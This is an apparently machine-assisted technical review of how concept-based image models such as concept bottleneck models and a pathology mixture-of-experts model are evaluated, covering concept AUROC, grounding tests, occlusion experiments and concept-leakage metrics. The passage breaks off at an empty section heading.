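Wang and colleagues argue that concept learning needn't be consistent across experts. Training pushes the experts towards different information, so each concept should be clearest in the expert whose view suits it best. This is plausible for the synergy expert but harder to accept for the redundancy expert, because redundant evidence is by definition present in both inputs. If the redundancy expert can detect cellularity from that evidence, the slide expert and the graph expert should be able to as well, especially since both receive the full set of inputs. Exceptions are possible, though, because the penalty doesn't guarantee that the redundancy expert uses only shared evidence. It has a weight of only 0.1 in the total loss and acts on the experts' predictions after noise.

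They also call the graph expert the model's diagnostic "heavy lifter", but point out that a high gate weight doesn't imply that an expert predicts many of the concepts well, because predicting the class and predicting the concepts are separate objectives. This is correct, but it describes the problem more than it explains it. If the expert with the most weight can't rank slides by mitotic activity, its mitotic score is a poor explanation of why it predicted "high-grade".

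The weight also doesn't prove that the cell graph is the best evidence. In *PathMoE*, Yu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the predecessor of ConceptM³oE on the same 199 slides. Adding cell graphs to the slide images lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, from 0.762 to 0.691 with one way of combining inputs, but raised it from 0.618 to 0.708 with another.

Wang and colleagues' last explanation is that the clean signal for cellularity and mitotic activity is "fundamentally cross-modal" and that the model routes the supervision accordingly. But the concept loss can't route supervision, because it gives each expert the same labels and the same weight. A version of the model without the cell graph has an AUROC of 0.700 in the column that probably shows mean concept AUROC. If it does, the patches alone contain a good deal of information about the concepts, though we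 can't tell from the average how much of it concerns cellularity.

The gate may instead influence concept learning through the class loss. An expert's share of the class-loss gradient, the signal that adjusts the network during training, is proportional to its gate weight. On a typical high-grade slide, the graph expert therefore gets about five times the redundancy expert's share, while its concept loss is weighted no more heavily than the other experts'. That could tune it more to the class than to the concepts. This explanation is weaker for the slide expert, whose gate weight is much smaller. Training also keeps the version of the model with the best macro-F1 on the validation slides, even if its concept scores are still changing at that point.

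A more specific reason for the graph expert's difficulty with cellularity may be how the graph is built. Yu and colleagues link each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours and then average over those neighbours. A nucleus has five links whether the tissue is crowded or sparse, so the links themselves don't show density, which has to come from the image features around each nucleus. ConceptM³oE probably builds its graphs the same way. If so, its graph expert has to recover cellularity from those features or from the patches.

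### Could the pattern be an artefact?

Chance is unlikely to produce an AUROC of 0.76 for a concept that is present in about a quarter of the slides and labeled on nearly all of them. Each fold has about 20 test slides. If 5 of them contain the concept, the standard error is 0.15 in a single fold but about 0.05 over ten folds, which gives an uninformative expert a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

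For a rarer concept it could. Wang and colleagues don't report how many slides had an ALK1 stain or how many of those were positive. If 40 slides were stained and 4 were positive, an uninformative expert could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, even with the AUROC computed over all the slides together. The true numbers may be better than this, but some markers do seem very rare. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-Informed Modeling for Pediatric Brain Tumor Classification from Whole-Slide Histopathology Images*, used slides from the same hospital. Every model they tested found either 20% or 30% of the gliomas with an H3 mutation, which suggests there were only about ten such gliomas. H3K27M, the marker for that mutation, is one of ConceptM³oE's ten concepts. Ten concepts and four experts also give 40 AUROCs, so even if no expert had learned anything, about two would fall outside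 a 95% range by chance.

The downward bias from pooling folds could explain scores below 0.5. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that even with ten folds, the pooled AUROC can fall below 0.3 on random data. The bias matters more when the real signal is weaker. Austin and colleagues also found larger effects when one label was much rarer than the other. In ConceptM³oE, pooling would therefore lower the scores of the experts that have the least information about a concept and widen the gap between them and the others. It wouldn't raise the redundancy and synergy experts' scores to 0.76. Wang and colleagues average over folds for their attribution scores and pool the folds for another analysis, but they don't specify which method they used for AUROC.

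Missing labels can't explain the gap by themselves, since the masks are the same for every expert. But they reduce the number of slides used to compute each AUROC, and they are probably not missing at random, because pathologists order a stain when they expect it to help with the diagnosis.

Errors in the GPT-4 labels are an even weaker explanation. GPT-4 agreed with the pathologist less often on mitotic activity than on cellularity, but both concepts show the gap, and so does ALK1, which GPT-4 didn't label. Random label errors also affect every expert's AUROC in the same way. If they lowered the redundancy expert's AUROC from a true 0.9 to 0.8, they couldn't also lower the slide expert's from a true 0.9 to 0.5 on the same slides.

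How the graded concepts were split into two groups is unspecified, and the split could also lower an AUROC to 0.5 if the positive group were a middle grade. Suppose a third of the slides have no necrosis, a third have some and a third have a lot, and an expert's score ranks them perfectly. If "some" is the positive group, its slides score higher than all those with none and lower than all those with a lot, so the AUROC is 0.5. Still, the same split would presumably apply to all four experts, and ALK1 has only two values.

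The gap for cellularity is therefore probably real, but the ALK1 figures are unreliable without counts. GFAP's high AUROC in all four experts may not reflect evidence specific to GFAP. Every expert learns from the class loss, and the class labels separate non-glial tumours from the rest, so an expert that recognises non-glial tumours can reach a high AUROC by giving them low GFAP scores and everything else high ones. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the high AUROC to GFAP being a near-universal glial marker, visible in every type of input.

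### What a usable table contains

Most papers give far less detail than Wang and colleagues. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) reports one concept AUROC per model and dataset, for example 83.9 out of 100 on Derm7pt, against 82.2 for an ordinary CBM. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses chest X-ray studies that each have a front and a side view. The AUROC is computed from the higher of the two views' probabilities for each disease, so a view that contributes nothing useful would be hard to spot.

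Breakdowns by layer are closer to a branch-by-concept table. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which aligns the axes of a network's layer with named concepts, compares the AUROC of 14 concepts at eight layers. *MVP-CBM* (2025) measures how strongly each concept is associated with each layer in a model for medical images. The association peaks at layer 8 for "dermoscopic patterns" but increases towards layer 12 for "border" and "shape", so the last layer would not suit every concept. *TFormer* (2022) breaks results down by input, comparing networks that use one type of data with networks that use several, on Derm7pt's seven checklist concepts and its diagnosis. The same comparison for ConceptM³oE, with one concept classifier trained only on patches and another only on cell graphs, would show directly whether predicting cellularity requires both.

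For each concept and branch, the table should give the AUROC, its confidence interval, and the numbers of slides labelled positive and negative. A cell might read "mitotic activity, graph expert: 0.48 (0.38 to 0.58), 40 positive, 110 negative". The counts are easy to supply. *Pay Less On Clinical Images* (2024), another study of Derm7pt, lists them for every grade of its concepts, such as 653 lesions with no streaks, 107 with regular streaks and 251 with irregular ones. The caption should explain how the grades were split and how the folds were combined. Because the branches score the same slides, a confidence interval for the difference between two branches' AUROCs, found by repeatedly resampling patients, is better for comparing them than two separate intervals.

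Gate weights belong in the same table, averaged by class, with the number of slides in each average. Wang and colleagues print the class sizes beside their gate weights. The slide counts matter most for ependymoma, where Yu and colleagues' results suggest only about one test slide per fold.

A branch's influence also depends on its class output, which is multiplied by the gate weight. Suppose the graph expert has a weight of 0.56 and favours "high-grade" over "low-grade" by 1 point, while the synergy expert has a weight of 0.12 and favours "low-grade" by 6 points. The graph expert then contributes 0.56 towards high-grade and the synergy expert 0.72 towards low-grade, so the synergy expert contributes more despite its smaller weight. The table should therefore list each branch's average contribution (weight times output) next to its gate weight.

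## Can a concept be predicted well from the wrong evidence?

A high concept AUROC, for one branch or a whole model, doesn't show that the score responds to the concept itself. Suppose half the slides in a collection show high-grade tumours and half low-grade ones. Necrosis is present in 90% of the high-grade slides and 10% of the low-grade ones. A model recognises grade perfectly but can't detect necrosis, so it gives every high-grade slide a necrosis score of 0.9 and every low-grade slide 0.1.

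If we pair a random slide that has necrosis with a random slide that doesn't, the first is high-grade 90% of the time and the second is low-grade 90% of the time. The scores are therefore in the right order in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and in the wrong order in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In the other 18%, both slides have the same grade and so the same score. Each of these ties counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated. But within either grade, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

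### Comparing images of the same class

This suggests a simple check, the within-class AUROC, which uses only pairs of images from the same class:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_y n_{1,y}\,n_{0,y}\,\text{AUROC}_y}{\sum_y n_{1,y}\,n_{0,y}}$$

Here $n_{1,y}$ and $n_{0,y}$ are the numbers of images in class *y* with and without the concept, and $\text{AUROC}_y$ is the AUROC among those images. Knowing the class doesn't help rank the two images in these pairs. The ordinary AUROC also includes these pairs, but they hardly affect it when there are many classes. With 200 bird species and the same number of images of each, at most one pair in 200 compares two birds of the same species.

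The check cannot be used with class-level labels. Every image in a class then has the same concept label, so either $n_{1,y}$ or $n_{0,y}$ is zero in every class and there are no pairs to compare.

AUROC within a species can also mislead when the labels do vary. CUB's test set has about 29 photographs per species. If 26 of them have a concept and 3 don't, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of 0.18 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, so only an average over many species is precise enough to use. The few exceptions in a class may also be labelling errors. Suppose all birds of a species have black wings, but crowdworkers missed them in a random 10% of the photographs. Every "negative" is then really a positive, so even a perfect model would score about 0.5 for that species.

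A high within-class AUROC doesn't prove grounding either. Male red-winged blackbirds have red shoulder patches and females don't. A model that tells the sexes apart by their overall colour would rank photographs of this species correctly without using the shoulder.

### Why CUB's labels reward species recognition

The usual class-level labels on CUB are the extreme version of the necrosis example, with 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%. A model that identifies the species and looks up that species' labels gets an AUROC of 1 for all 112 concepts.

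Those lists often don't describe the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that they agree with the crowdworkers' labels for the same concepts on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that crowdworkers were most certain of discards almost half of the pairs but raises agreement to just 84%, so hesitant guesses aren't the main cause of the disagreement. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same overall figure, 82.5%.

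Some of the disagreement comes from the majority vote, which labels parts that are out of view and erases real differences between birds of the same species. The rest comes from the crowdworkers' mistakes. For example, Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the crowdworker also described the body and tail.

In 64–65% of the disagreements, the crowdworker marked a concept as present but the class-level label was "absent". Hidden parts would normally cause the opposite disagreement, so they probably explain fewer of the disagreements than the vote and the crowdworkers' errors do. Still, agreement is lowest for the concepts that are hardest to see, and some of the errors may be guesses about parts that were out of view. A class-level "present" is also less reliable than a class-level "absent", which is far more common. For 17 of the concepts, Bader and colleagues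 seem to have counted only images whose species has the concept, and agreement was 57.5% on those images.

A model that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw would match the class-level labels on about 82% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a CEM that match them on 95%, and they conclude that accuracies well above 82% are only possible if the model predicts what is typical of the species. This is a little too strict, because it assumes that the crowdworkers were always right about the photograph. Where a crowdworker was wrong, a model could match the class-level label by identifying the concept correctly from the photograph. But this is unlikely to account for most of the 13 points.

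The scores also look like copied lists. When rounded to 0 or 1, the CEM's 112 scores differ from the nearest species' list in 3.9 places on average, while the crowdworkers' labels for a photograph differ from its own species' list in about 20 places.

Testing on instance-level labels doesn't necessarily reveal the copying. A CBM trained on class-level labels matched the crowdworkers' labels on 81.1% of pairs, slightly more than a CBM trained on the crowdworkers' labels (80.0%). Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of labels describe the same attributes. It also means that predicting a species' typical attributes is about as accurate as learning from labels of individual photographs.

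### Where the evidence lies in the image

Researchers first looked for this problem using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made these maps for photographs whose concepts their CBMs had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both a joint and an independent CBM. For "leg color", three saliency methods all missed the leg. The maps covered only a handful of photographs, and the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

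They also ran a test that needs no maps, using knee X-rays with instance-level labels. For each of the ten concepts, they trained models to predict the arthritis grade from that concept alone. Models given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grade steps. A joint CBM that used its own score for the concept had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, so the score must have drawn on evidence in the X-ray beyond the named concept. Independent CBMs, whose concept encoder never learns from the grade, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true values.

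Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned the inspection of maps into a score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They find the point in the image that most affects a concept score, draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it, and check whether the box contains the body part that the concept describes. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of images that pass, averaged over concepts. Ordinary CBMs with eight backbone networks scored between 11.7 and 26.2, although they classified 77–82% of the birds correctly. If the images are 224 pixels wide, as is usual for such networks, a randomly placed box would contain a given point up to 16% of the time, so some of these CBMs did no better than chance.

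Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which blends the features from all parts of the image before the model predicts any concept. Their own model compares each location with learned examples of bird parts, and it scored between 42.4 and 70.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they used a saliency method (Grad-CAM++) to locate the evidence in the older models, but used built-in maps for their own. An older model's poor score could be partly due to the saliency method.

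Instead of a saliency method, Saralajew and colleagues used the constrained model described earlier, which computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the location of the evidence is known exactly. They trained it once with class-level labels and once with instance-level labels, both times without giving it the locations of the body parts. They counted a score as correctly located if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They tested only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, which gave about 68,000 cases with class-level training and 77,000 with instance-level training.

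| Concepts about the | Correctly located, class-level labels | Correctly located, instance-level labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model uses the head to predict concepts all over the bird. The head is very distinctive of the species, which determines every label. The 0.80 for head concepts is therefore weak evidence that they are grounded, since a model that always used the head would also do well on them. Instance-level labels make the results more even, but still not good. A randomly placed patch would be close enough to a given point about 7% of the time, so the figures for tails and legs are at or below chance.

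A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. A model passed a case if the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. The model trained on class-level labels passed in 51.9% of cases and the one trained on instance-level labels in 56.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Average pooling can't be the whole explanation, because this model doesn't use it and, with class-level labels, still predicts body concepts from the head. The localisation test provides no direct evidence about standard CBMs and CEMs, whose features cover too much of the image to trace a score to one place.

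### Hiding the evidence

Any model can be tested by hiding part of an image. If a score for tail colour depends on the tail, it should change when the tail is covered but not when something else is. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured both changes in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. On CUB, they blacked out the area around a body part. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, and a set of simple drawings with either a triangle or a square in each position. The table shows the average change in a concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

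| Model and images | Hiding the concept's own region | Hiding another concept's region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CEM, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, drawings | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM, drawings | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On CUB, it makes almost no difference which part of the bird is missing. The CBM does much better on the drawings, where the shape in one position gives no clue to the shape in another. The CEM doesn't do much better on them, even though it also predicts their class perfectly. Clean labels alone therefore don't guarantee grounding.

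Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes they could make outside a concept's region. In the drawings, such changes could move the CBM's scores across the full range from 0 to 1. But the same CBM responded correctly when they hid a shape. The search shows how far someone could manipulate the scores, not what determines them in ordinary images.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts instead of blacking them out and got nearly the same result for the CEM. Blurring the relevant part lowered its concept score by 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than blurring a random area and only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would see them barely move when the classification changed.

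Reporting the change only as a probability may hide some of the CEM's response. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in logits. Such a fall could reorder images and lower the AUROC, so reporting the change in logits as well would be useful. It would not help the user, who sees only the probability.

The constrained model responded much more strongly. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and blurring the relevant part lowered them by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The model showed the same bias towards the head, as its scores fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head but by only 0.135 for the others.

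In one example from Huang, Song and colleagues, a CBM gives a bird's "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gives it 82.7% after they remove the entire head from the photograph. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) includes a hummingbird for which several concept scores rise when the relevant parts are masked, while the species prediction stays correct.

### How the choice of labels changes what a model learns

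Most of these failures come from CUB, so they could reflect its labels more than the design of CBMs. Furby and colleagues tested this with pictures of playing cards. Each version of their dataset has 10,000 images of three cards on a random background. The concepts are the individual cards, such as the four of clubs, and the class is the hand's rank in three-card poker. Every card labelled as present is visible.

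In one version, the cards in each image are random. In another, they form poker hands, with each rank equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others. A third version has class-level labels, with one fixed set of three cards for each rank, such as the two, three and four of hearts for a straight flush.

Concept accuracy was above 99.8% in all three versions. Furby and colleagues used a saliency method to measure what share of the positive evidence for each card came from that card rather than the other two. In the random and poker versions, that share was mostly 70–80%. In an ordinary network with no concept training, it was 30–40%, about what an even split among the three cards would give. In the class-level version, it was low for most concepts.

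In the straight flush, the two, three and four of hearts always appear together, so a model can predict all three from any one of them, and the labels don't identify which card is which. The model did correctly locate the four of clubs, which appears in two hands with different cards. So class-level labels are a problem mainly because they make concepts occur together.

Furby and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays from CheXpert. To imitate class-level labels, they kept only the most common combination of three findings, and did the same for four and five. The three findings were lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and support devices such as pacemakers. Each had a concept AUROC of 1.0, but the saliency maps highlighted much the same area for all three. Since the findings always occur together, all three AUROCs measure the ability to recognise the combination.

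With the original instance-level labels, AUROC was lower (0.91 for lung opacity in a sequential CBM), but the maps differed between findings. They often overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined, though not closely. Even for the best-located finding, just under 40% of the positive evidence lay inside the outline. Choosing between the two models by AUROC would therefore favor the one with worse grounding.

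Raman and colleagues give a mathematical version of the same argument. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and *s* facts about them each imply the value of a further concept with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose also that each fact holds in at least a share β of the images. They show that a model can then predict the further concept, without looking for it, with an error of at most

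$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers wrong clues, and the second covers images with no clue. With five clues, each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the error is at most 5% + 3% = 8%. The second term assumes the clues are independent, which bird attributes aren't, so the real error could be larger. The concept loss doesn't separate this shortcut from real detection unless the training images include enough exceptions.

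More varied combinations of concepts provide these exceptions. Raman and colleagues trained models on different shares of the available combinations and measured how far apart a model's scores could be for two images with the same true value of a concept. Training on half of the combinations reduced this gap to 0.06 on drawings with eight shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

### When is correlated context good evidence?

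People use context too. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow will say that its legs are black even if they are hidden in grass. This inference is reasonable if a concept score is meant to describe the bird, and not only what is visible in the photograph. A model that used only a small patch of the image would also predict concepts such as body shape poorly, and Saralajew and colleagues found that very small patches lower concept accuracy.

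This defence works as long as the correlation stays the same. In the necrosis example, the model that only recognises grade will keep its AUROC of 0.90 in any hospital where half the tumours are high-grade and necrosis is present in 90% of high-grade and 10% of low-grade tumours. In a hospital with the same mix of grades but necrosis in 60% of high-grade and 40% of low-grade tumours, its AUROC is only 0.60.

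The effect of changing the test images depends on which correlation the change breaks. Koh and colleagues pasted CUB birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path, and for the test they shuffled the types among species. The CBMs' concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on ordinary CUB. The increase was fairly small because many species share each concept, so the model had seen each concept against many backgrounds during training. Species was more closely tied to background, and a standard network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48–50% for the CBMs.

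The results are much worse when the misleading context is the rest of the bird. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping the species recognisable, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown. They generated each picture alongside one of a bird that naturally has the new attribute, and linked the two generation processes so that the attribute carried over to the first bird. After automatic filtering and human checks, they had 38,400 images of 33 species.

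Independent and joint CBMs were about 97% accurate on CUB's concepts, but they detected the new attribute in only 40.8% and 34.3% of the images, respectively. A CEM detected it in 45.7%, and people in 94.0%. The low rates could partly reflect a tendency to predict few concepts of any kind in unfamiliar images. One CBM in the comparison detected the new attribute in 0.4% of images and never predicted the old one, which suggests that it predicted almost no concepts. But the independent and joint CBMs still predicted the removed attribute in nearly half of the images, which such a tendency can't explain. These are hit rates at a fixed threshold, so an AUROC comparing altered and unaltered birds would be a useful addition.

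Class-level labels aren't the only cause of these failures. CBMs trained on instance-level labels did no better, at 32.8% and 27.1%. CLIP and similar models, which were trained on captioned images without CUB labels, chose the original attribute two to three times as often as chance. Labeling each photograph carefully doesn't remove the correlation between species and attribute, because real blue jays always have blue crowns.

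Relying on context also causes problems when someone uses the concepts to check the class. If 112 scores all come from recognising the species, they aren't 112 separate reasons for the classification. A model that mistakes a crow for a raven will also output the raven's concepts, and the explanation will look consistent because it repeats the mistake. Raman and colleagues raise a similar objection to the defence. They argue that using correlated features can make concept predictions more accurate but blurs the separation between concepts and classes that the explanation depends on.

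Correcting a concept score can mislead the label predictor even if the correlation behind the score is stable. Suppose a "curved beak" score really measures how much the bird's head looks like a hawk's. The label predictor learns to treat a high score as strong evidence for a hawk. If a user sees a curved beak and changes the score from 0.2 to 1, the label predictor responds as if the whole head looked like a hawk's. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but don't test corrections directly. The simulated corrections of Koh and colleagues on CUB wouldn't reveal the problem, because they replaced scores, only for visible parts, with the class-level labels of the correct species. A real user would instead describe the bird in the photograph.

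## What is concept leakage, and why can AUROC miss it?

Concept leakage is information in a concept's representation, about the class or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept carries. A concept score can contain this extra information even when it ranks every image correctly.

In a hypothetical set of 100 skin lesions, 50 have a blue-whitish veil. Of those, 40 are melanomas, compared with 10 of the 50 without a veil. Two models score the veil as follows.

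| Lesions | Number | Plain model | Leaky model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veil, melanoma | 40 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Veil, not melanoma | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No veil, melanoma | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| No veil, not melanoma | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both models, every lesion with a veil scores higher than every lesion without one, so both have a concept AUROC of 1. Both also have a within-class AUROC of 1 and are 100% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. But a label predictor using the plain model's score can do no better than predicting "melanoma" whenever there is a veil, which is right for 80 of the 100 lesions. With the leaky model's score, it can classify all 100 correctly, because the second decimal encodes the class.

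AUROC misses this because it never compares two veiled lesions with each other, such as one scored 0.91 and one scored 0.90. Real networks don't encode the class so neatly in the second decimal, but any variation in scores among veiled lesions that correlates with the class leaks information about the class in the same way. A reader who sees 0.91 instead of 0.90 will assume that the veil is slightly clearer.

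### Leakage without class labels

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept scores can leak even when the encoder is never trained on class labels. Joint training is therefore not the only cause of leakage, although joint CBMs leaked much more than independent ones in Margeloiu and colleagues' knee X-ray test.

One of their experiments uses points on a plane instead of images. Each point has exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two classes cuts across the concepts. A network given the true concepts classified 74.5% of the test points correctly. The researchers then trained an encoder on the concept labels alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict the class from the encoder's three scores. This network was 95.9% accurate, close to the 99.3% of a network given the points' coordinates.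 The encoder chose the right concept for only 87.0% of the points.

The extra accuracy is possible because each score depends on how far a point is from the concept's boundary. Together, the three scores nearly determine each point's position on the plane, which the second network can use to predict its class. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function distorted this position information and lowered accuracy to 89.5%, which is still 15 points more than the true concepts allow.

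Even concepts that never occur can leak. Mahinpei and colleagues removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to detect "four" and "five". The true labels were zero for every image, so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Concept AUROC would be undefined here because there are no positives. Yet a network that used the encoder's two scores to tell odd from even was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score that helps predict the class therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the concept matters for it.

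### When one concept's score predicts another

AUROC can reveal some leakage if it compares each score with the labels of other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues did this with three artificial concepts, here called P, Q and R. They are independent of each other, each is present half the time, and the class is positive if at least two are present. In a joint CBM trained on all three, the AUROCs were:

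| | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels of P | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Labels of Q | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Labels of R | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

An ordinary report would include only the diagonal, which is perfect. Because the concepts are independent, the other entries should be 0.50.

Leaked class information would explain most of the excess. Suppose the score for P separates P's two values perfectly and, among cases with the same value of P, ranks positive cases above negative ones. Cases with Q are more often positive, so this score also ranks them higher on average, and its AUROC for Q is 0.625.

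The leakage was worse when the researchers left R out of the model. P and Q determine the class when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise it depends on R. The true values of P and Q therefore allow an accuracy of at most 75% and a class AUROC of at most 0.875. The joint CBM nevertheless reached a class AUROC of 0.999. Its scores for P and Q still had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for their own concepts, but they also predicted the missing R with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74.

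### The impurity scores

Two measures summarise such tables. Both come from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The oracle impurity score (OIS) starts from a matrix like the one above. As *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains, each entry is the AUROC for predicting one concept's labels from another concept's representation. The OIS compares this matrix, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$, with an "oracle" matrix $\pi(c, c)$ that uses the true labels in place of the scores:

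$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F$$

The double bars mean squaring all the differences, adding them up and taking the square root, and *k* is the number of concepts. Real concepts often occur together, and subtracting the oracle matrix avoids counting a score as impure for reflecting that. The result ranges from 0 (no impurity) to 1 (the maximum).

For P, Q and R, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The six off-diagonal differences range from 0.13 to 0.17 and their squares add up to 0.136, so the OIS is about 0.25. This is approximate because the OIS normally trains a small classifier for each prediction, and that classifier can extract more information than the raw score shows. The same calculation gives only 0.22 for the model without R, although that model leaks more, because its concept set has no labels for R and the information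 about R doesn't enter the matrix. The OIS can also rise without any leakage, because errors on the diagonal count as impurity.

Information can also be spread over several scores. Suppose a lesion has a veil exactly when the last digits of its network score and its streak score are both odd or both even. The two scores together predict the veil perfectly, but neither predicts it alone, so the OIS would miss the leak.

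The niche impurity score (NIS) is designed for such cases. For each concept *i*, it ranks all the scores by how closely they are associated with that concept. Those above a threshold β form the concept's niche. A classifier then tries to predict the concept from all the scores outside the niche, and its AUROC is the niche impurity, $\text{NI}_i(\beta)$. The NIS averages this over the concepts and over all thresholds:

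$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta$$

A value of 0.5 means the scores outside the niche don't help predict the concepts, and 1 means they predict every concept perfectly. Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract what the true concepts share. If two concepts are naturally correlated, a perfectly clean model can score above 0.5, because at high thresholds each concept falls outside the other's niche but still helps predict that other concept.

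### Measuring leakage in bits

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) directly measure leaked information about the class, which neither impurity score does. They use two quantities from information theory. Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. If an image is equally likely to show melanoma or not, the class has an entropy of 1 bit. An 80:20 split has 0.72 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information, *I*, is how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

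Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ gives about the class *y*, compared with the true concept $c_i$. Parisini and colleagues divide it by the entropy of the class and count a negative difference as 0, which the small plus sign indicates:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\left[\,I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\,\right]_{+}}{H(y)}$$

In the example with 100 lesions, the uncertainty about the class starts at 1 bit. Knowing whether a lesion has a veil leaves an 80:20 split, or 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the true concept gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the class. The plain model's score gives the same 0.28 bits, so its CTL is 0. The leaky model has the same concept AUROC, but its score removes all the uncertainty, so it gives 1 bit and its CTL is (1 − 0.28) / 1 = 0.72.

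The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as follows, with a slightly different normalisation from the original:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\left[\,I(\hat{c}_j; \hat{c}_i) - I(c_j; c_i)\,\right]_{+}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_j)}\,\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)}}$$

Leaked class information is enough to raise the ICL. Suppose irregular streaks match the class for 80% of lesions, as the veil does, and are otherwise unrelated to the veil. The true concepts share about 0.10 bits. If each score contains the class as well as its own concept, the scores share 1 bit and each has an entropy of 1.72 bits. The ICL is then (1 − 0.10) / 1.72, or about 0.53, although neither score was meant to contain anything about the other concept.

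The subtraction in the CTL can also hide leakage. Suppose a "veil" score actually reports whether the lesion is large, and size matches the class for 80% of lesions too. The score gives 0.28 bits about the class, the same as the true veil, so the CTL is 0 even though the information comes from something else. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), by Makonnen and colleagues, avoids this by asking how much the scores add once the true concepts are known:

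$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

If size and veil are unrelated within each class, this comes to 0.18 bits for the size-based score.

Estimating these entropies from limited data is difficult, and it is the main aim of Makonnen and colleagues' paper. Ten yes-or-no concepts already give 1,024 combinations, most of which will have few images or none. A common solution is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and use the difference in their losses as the estimate, which then depends on how well the classifiers learn. The measure also can't detect leakage on CUB with class-level labels if every species has a unique list of concepts. The list then determines the species, so $H(y \mid c)$ is zero and the leakage is zero by definition.

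*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage more simply, as the model's class accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. This definition has the same limitation. If the 74.5% in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment is close to the best possible, the leakage there is about 21 percentage points.

### How well do the measures track a model's behaviour?

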